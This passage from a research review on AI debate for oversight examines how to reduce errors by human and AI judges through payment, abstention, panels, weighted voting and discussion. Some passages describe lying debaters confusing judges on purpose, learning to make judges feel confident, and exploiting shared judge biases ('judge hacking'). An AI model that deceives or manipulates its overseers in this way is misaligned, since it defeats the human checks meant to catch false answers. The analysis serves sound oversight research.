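Khan et al. and Parrish et al. both selected their judges, but neither study reports how the rejected candidates would have done on the main debates, so the benefit of selection is unknown.

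### Paying for accuracy

Paying judges for correct verdicts should reduce careless mistakes. This requires knowing the correct answers, but a developer could mix in some debates with known answers and pay for correct verdicts on those, as long as judges can't tell which they are.

There is little evidence on whether paying judges for correct answers makes them more reliable. In *Confirmation bias*, half of the participants knew they could earn an extra £6, and this had no detectable effect on their accuracy. But the bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5, when imitating the participant's way of questioning the model, would improve by at least 10 percentage points on 72 other questions, rather than on the participant's own accuracy. Nobody earned it. Participants had no obvious way to work towards it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of paying for correct answers.

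The bonus in the detective debates rewarded correct verdicts, adding 50 cents to a $4.50 fee. But Liu and colleagues offered it to every judge, so we can't tell whether it helped. Money is also unlikely to do much to reduce errors that even a careful judge would make.

### Letting judges abstain

A judge who can decline to answer should make fewer mistakes on the cases they do answer. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges were more accurate after reading arguments when abstaining paid more. A developer could also discard less confident verdicts afterwards, such as those with confidence below 85 out of 100 in the experiments by Carro and colleagues or below 75% in the one by Khan and colleagues.

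Losing verdicts in this way can be worthwhile. The number of verdicts that training needs is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so the information from each debate is roughly:

share of verdicts kept × (1 − 2e)²

| | Share kept | Error rate | Information per debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all verdicts | 100% | 39% | 0.05 |
| Carro and colleagues, confident verdicts | 28% | 25% | 0.07 |
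| Khan and colleagues, all verdicts | 100% | 12% | 0.58 |
| Khan and colleagues, confident verdicts | 65% | 6% | 0.50 |

Discarding uncertain verdicts would help a developer only if its judges are often wrong. Giving uncertain verdicts less weight would be better than discarding them, because one that is right 56% of the time still contains a little information.

The remedy also depends on confident judges being right more often. In the detective debates they weren't, so keeping only confident verdicts would have made the results worse. A lying debater who is about to lose might confuse the judge on purpose to avoid a verdict. If confident verdicts earn a larger reward, debaters will learn to make judges feel sure.

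Carro and colleagues also found that judges who began with low confidence benefited more from debate. A developer could therefore save time by asking judges for their initial answers and holding debates only when they are unsure. But judges who are confidently wrong would then get no debate, and they would need it most.

### Remedies against noise and bias

| Remedy | Effect on noise | Effect on bias | Main cost | Tested with human judges of AI debates? |
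|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative judgement | Removes severity | None if judges share the bias | Many comparisons | No |
| Rubrics and checklists | Probably some reduction | Unknown; debaters may exploit the criteria | Narrower judgements | Proposed only |
| Training | Small, mainly for beginners | Little evidence | Time, and regular checks for drift | Used, but not compared |
| Severity correction | Removes stable severity, often a small part of the noise | None if judges share the bias | Judges must have cases in common | No |
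| Swapping speaking order | None, unless two judges read opposite orders | Stops order from favouring one side on average | Up to twice the judging | Used, but not compared |
| Equal word limits | Little | Should reduce the advantage of length | Less room to explain | Used, but not compared |
| Hiding the model's own answer | Unknown | Should reduce deference | Loses useful evidence | No |
| Arguments for both answers | No clear effect | Helped when the model was wrong | Worse calibration | Yes, with one argument per side |
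| Selecting judges | Removes some weak judges | Only biases that the test contains | Test debates and rejected candidates | Used, but not compared |
| Paying for accuracy | Unknown | Unlikely to help much | Money and an answer key | Used, but not compared |
| Abstention | Helps if confidence tracks accuracy | May reward debaters who create confidence or confusion | Lost verdicts on hard questions | Yes, mostly by discarding verdicts afterwards |

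## Panels of judges and how to combine their verdicts

Another way to reduce error is to ask several judges about the same debate. The mathematical case for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose every judge is right with the same probability p, which is above 50%, and their errors are independent. A majority of the judges is then right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

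probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%.

The assumption of independence rarely holds. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, due to causes such as shared evidence, concepts and distractions. In AI debate, the transcript is shared evidence.

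Suppose judges are right only 20% of the time on a fifth of the questions, perhaps because the false answer sounds like common sense, and 82.5% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a panel now helps much less:

| Judges on the panel | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 77.9% |
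| 9 | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80.0% |

No panel can exceed 80% accuracy, because a large panel gets nearly all of the misleading fifth of the questions wrong. More generally, a very large panel gets a question right if more than half of all possible judges would, and it gets half of the questions right on which they would split evenly.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that larger groups can be more accurate than smaller ones even though they remain fallible. Their theorem requires that, for any given margin, judges exceed 50% accuracy by that margin on at least as many questions as they fall short by it. Without that condition, adding judges can make the verdict worse. If judges are right 99% of the time on 45% of questions and 45% of the time on the other 55%, one judge is right 69.3% of the time, three judges 68.4%, and a huge panel only 45%.

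Shared errors also make a unanimous verdict weaker evidence. When three judges with 70% accuracy all agree, they are right 93% of the time if their errors are independent, but 81% of the time in the example with the misleading fifth.

### How many judges a panel is really worth

If k judges give numerical scores whose errors each have variance σ² and correlate with each other at ρ, the variance of the error in their average score is:

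σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and this becomes σ²/k, the ordinary benefit of averaging. If ρ is 0.3, three judges reduce the variance to 53% of a single judge's and nine reduce it to 38%, but no number of judges can reduce it below 30%. Dividing σ² by the formula gives the number of independent judges that would do as well:

effective number of judges = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven developers as a panel. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculates that the majority would have been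 right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem of shared errors, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

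Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same tasks would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. That estimate is probably too high, because the study treated the answer that most of 100 people chose as correct, so it didn't count mistakes that most people make.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which exam researchers use, looks similar but measures something else. If two judges' scores correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k judges' scores is:

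kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take 12 examiners to reach a reliability of 0.9 if their average correlation were 0.44, as it was for the university history examiners. At 0.75, the figure for a typical English A-level paper, it would take three. The formula can overestimate a panel's reliability, as it did for the 2014 NeurIPS committees.

A high correlation between judges' scores (r) raises a panel's reliability, but a high correlation between their errors (ρ) lowers its accuracy. Without an answer key, nobody can tell how much of r comes from shared errors. For example, suppose the variance of each judge's scores is one part truth, half a part shared bias and one and a half parts individual noise. Any two judges' scores then correlate at 0.5. A panel of ten has a reliability of 0.91, but its average score correlates with the truth at only 0.78, and adding more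 judges could not raise that above 0.82.

### Giving better judges more weight

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge on the panel. If one judge is right 85% of the time and two others 65%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 81% of the time. The ideal weight for an independent judge with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). That is 1.73 for the best judge here and 0.62 for each of the others, so the other two can't outvote the best judge even together.

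Setting these weights requires knowing how accurate each judge is. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate this without an answer key. Their method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judge matches it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the judges who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. If most judges are competent and make different mistakes, this method can identify the careless ones.

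Majority voting fails when most judges share an error. Suppose five people judge 100 debates, and the longer argument is right in 60 of them. Three judges always choose the longer argument. The other two judge the content, and each is right 80% of the time, whether or not the longer argument is right. The three determine every majority verdict, so the majority is right in 60 debates. Each careful judge agrees with the majority in 48 of those debates and in 8 of the other 40.

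The method therefore rates the three judges who favour length as 100% accurate and the two careful judges as 56% accurate, although their true accuracies are 60% and 80%. It gives the careful judges almost no weight, and repeating the steps does not change the result.

Kohli's results show that weighting judges' votes helps little when the judges share errors. On the sentence task, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority, though it did slightly better than the majority on one of the study's other tasks. Weights based on an answer key raised accuracy on the sentence task only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

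A developer could instead estimate each judge's accuracy from debates with known answers. In the example above, this would correctly favour the two careful judges, provided the longer argument was wrong in enough of the test debates.

### Panels of people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists confidence weighting, pooling several raters and discussion before rating among its open questions about human oversight. Carro and colleagues tested all three in their debates about technology. They simulated panels by sorting judges from three of their experiments into 72 groups of three, whose members had separately read the same debate. They then calculated how each group would have voted. In the weighted version, more confident judges' votes counted for more.

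| Protocol | What the figures measure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | None held |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | None held |
| Discussion among people | 127 individuals | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 individuals | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Accuracy rose by 19.4 points under both kinds of voting (p = .028), the largest gain of any protocol in the study. Most of the gain came from the debate, because the people in these groups had already improved by 13 points individually. Part of the rest came from a lower starting point. Majority voting pushes accuracy further from 50% in either direction. Across the three experiments, about 48% of individuals were right before the debate and 59% afterwards, so voting lowered the starting figure and raised the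 final one.

The final figures better show what voting adds. The majority vote's 62.5% was about 4 points above the individual average, which is roughly the gain Condorcet's formula predicts for three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. The groups included only two-thirds of the people in that average, so the comparison is approximate. Weighting votes by confidence produced two more correct verdicts out of 72, which could easily be chance.

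A group's accuracy depended heavily on its members' initial beliefs, and three people who share a misconception are not much better than one. When most members had started with the true general belief about the technology, the majority verdict after the debate was right 83% of the time. When most had started with the false one, it was right 42% of the time.

Group discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After reading the debate and answering, 127 people discussed it in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Six changed from the wrong answer to the right one and seven changed from right to wrong, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate.

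### Why discussion worked for the height of the Eiffel Tower

An earlier experiment found large benefits from discussion. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions, and afterwards everyone gave a revised estimate alone.

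Averaging four groups' answers produced 49% less error than averaging 1,400 people's initial estimates. Individuals' errors fell by 31% after discussion. On questions the groups hadn't discussed, a second attempt reduced the error of averaged estimates by less than 3%, so the benefit didn't come only from having more time to think.

A single group's answer, however, was no better than the average of five independent estimates, and two groups were no better than ten individuals. The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues averaged three or more groups. Discussion made estimates more alike within each group but more different between groups, and it made the groups' answers less biased. Averaging several groups kept the lower bias and cancelled much of the variation between groups. Carro and colleagues scored individuals after one discussion and never combined the verdicts of several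 groups.

That doesn't explain why individuals improved in one experiment and not in the other. A more likely reason is that participants in the two experiments had different things to share. Someone estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower might know how tall a nearby building is, and telling the group adds information. People who have just read the same debate have mostly seen the same arguments, including the replies to them. *Jury Theorems* similarly describes deliberation as a way of sharing sources that gives little benefit to members who already think alike.

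The type of answer matters too. A numerical estimate can improve by a small amount, and a group can settle on a number that none of its members first proposed, whereas a judge choosing between two answers can only keep the first choice or switch. Carro and colleagues had only 127 participants, so they could also have missed a modest benefit.

Mercier and Claidière, in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, describe a general trade-off in which discussion reduces independence but has made individual answers more accurate in small groups. Judges of AI debates could follow the design of Navajas and colleagues by holding several separate discussions and combining the verdicts. It might also help for each judge to check a different claim before they meet, so that each has something new to tell the others. Neither idea appears to have been tested on AI debates.

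### Panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges. They instructed some judges on each panel to hold the true general belief and the rest to hold the false one. The true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels, and the false belief did in the other half. "Identical" panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In "diverse" panels, the judges were a mix of five models, and each had a different demographic persona.

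| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 identical judges, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | None held |
| 7 identical judges, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | None held |
| 3 identical judges, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 identical judges, free to disagree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 identical judges, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
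| 3 diverse judges, free to disagree | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 diverse judges, free to disagree | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for voting and forced agreement are for panels' decisions, and the others are for individual judges.

Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy by 4.9 points (p = .022). But 4.1% of these panels never agreed, and the researchers counted them as wrong, which could account for most of the drop. A developer could send these cases to another panel instead.

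The evidence that discussion produced conformity is stronger. Among three identical judges who were free to disagree, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the judges had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. The majority had a strong influence whether or not it was right. Minority judges who started with the right answer changed it somewhat more often than those who started with the wrong one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

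Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in the diverse panels of seven, by 6 points (p = .006). The gain in the diverse panels of three was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the diverse panels of seven, judges in the minority who held the false belief switched to the right answer 28% of the time, while those who held the true belief abandoned it 11% of the time. Diversity may have caused this by giving the judges different arguments to offer.

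The experiment can't separate that from other explanations, because the judges in diverse panels differed in both model and persona. These judges also adhered less closely to the instruction to hold a false belief, which may have made them easier to correct. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels, so discussion might not be the best way to use them.

Panels of seven did no better than panels of three in any protocol, but this is weak evidence about the effect of panel size. A larger panel normally helps because it is less likely to have a wrong majority by chance. In this experiment, the experimenters gave half of the panels of each size a majority with the false belief, so adding judges could not make a wrong majority less likely. The majority vote in panels of three was right 95% of the time when most judges held the true belief and 12% of the time when most held the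 false one.

### Mixing people and AI models

People and AI models may make different mistakes, which would make a mixed panel more useful than a panel of only one kind. In the COVID-19 study, the errors of GPT-4o and the human judges correlated at about 0.24, compared with 0.39 among Kohli's AI models, although the tasks were very different. When the human and the model agreed, as they did in 68% of debates, they must have been right about 79% of the time, compared with about 70% for either alone. A developer could accept those verdicts and send the other 32% of debates to more judges.

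Carro and colleagues put each human judge in a chat with two AI judges, without telling the person what they were talking to. They assigned each AI judge to argue for one of the two answers, so the chat resembled a second short debate more than a meeting of independent judges. The human judges' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the chat, which wasn't statistically significant. The AI judges became less accurate, losing most of what they had gained from the debate.

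This is therefore weak evidence against mixed panels. Carro and colleagues cite work by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and AI models outperformed groups of only people or only models.

### A panel or more debates?

Hiring three judges for every debate uses up verdicts that could have gone to other debates. If the purpose is to estimate how often a model wins, N verdicts spread over panels of k judges give an estimate with variance:

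σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/N

Here σ² is the variance of a single verdict and ρ is the correlation between two judges' verdicts on the same debate. The variance of the estimate is smallest when each debate has one judge (k = 1). If ρ is 0.3, panels of three need 1.6 times as many verdicts as single judges for the same precision. Counting ten judges' votes on the same 100 cases as 1,000 independent observations would also make the result look too certain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* warns of this problem for AI judges.

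Combining each panel's votes into a single majority verdict doesn't help either. With information measured as (1 − 2e)², as before, one judge with a 30% error rate provides 0.16. A majority of three such judges, with independent errors, has an error rate of 21.6% and provides 0.32, but it requires three verdicts, so each contributes only 0.11.

Since AI systems can easily produce new debates, having three judges each evaluate a different debate will often improve training more than having all three evaluate the same one. Panels make more sense when a particular verdict matters, such as whether a model is safe to release, or when a developer wants to avoid rewarding tricks that work on only some judges.

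### Panels against a debater who learns

Juries, as Voudouris proposed, might also limit judge hacking. A debater who always faces the same judge can learn that person's weaknesses. A panel chosen at random from a diverse pool is harder to exploit, because a trick has to fool most of its members.

Suppose a trick fools 30% of a pool of people, and judges drawn at random from that pool decide debates by majority vote. The trick works in 30% of debates with one judge, 22% with three and 10% with nine. If it fools 60% of the pool, it works in 60% of debates with one judge, 65% with three and 73% with nine. Panels therefore make tricks that fool a minority work less often and tricks that fool a majority work more often, so training would favour tricks that exploit biases most people share.

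Panels have this effect only if the reward depends on the majority verdict. Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded each AI player according to its share of the votes. With a human panel, a trick that fools 30% of judges would then earn 30% of the reward on average, however many judges there were. The panel would make the reward less noisy but wouldn't change which tricks are rewarded.

The majority rule can also magnify a small bias that all the judges share. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, manipulative presentation moved judges by 8.6 points. If this reduced each judge's chance of picking the true side in a close debate from 54.3% to 45.7%, the majority's chance would fall by about 13 points with three judges and 21 with nine.

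A diverse panel can help only with weaknesses that differ between people. Prior beliefs clearly differ, so a developer can avoid panels in which everyone starts with the same misconception. A representative panel won't help, though, if most of the population holds that misconception. A preference for longer arguments may be much more widely shared, and equal word limits would probably reduce its effect more than adding judges would.

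The case for juries as a defence is still mostly theoretical, because nobody appears to have trained debaters against a panel of people. A developer who did so could keep some judges out of training and compare the two groups' verdicts on the same debates. If the debaters won with false answers more often before the training judges, they would have learned weaknesses particular to those judges. The comparison wouldn't reveal a trick that worked equally well on both groups.
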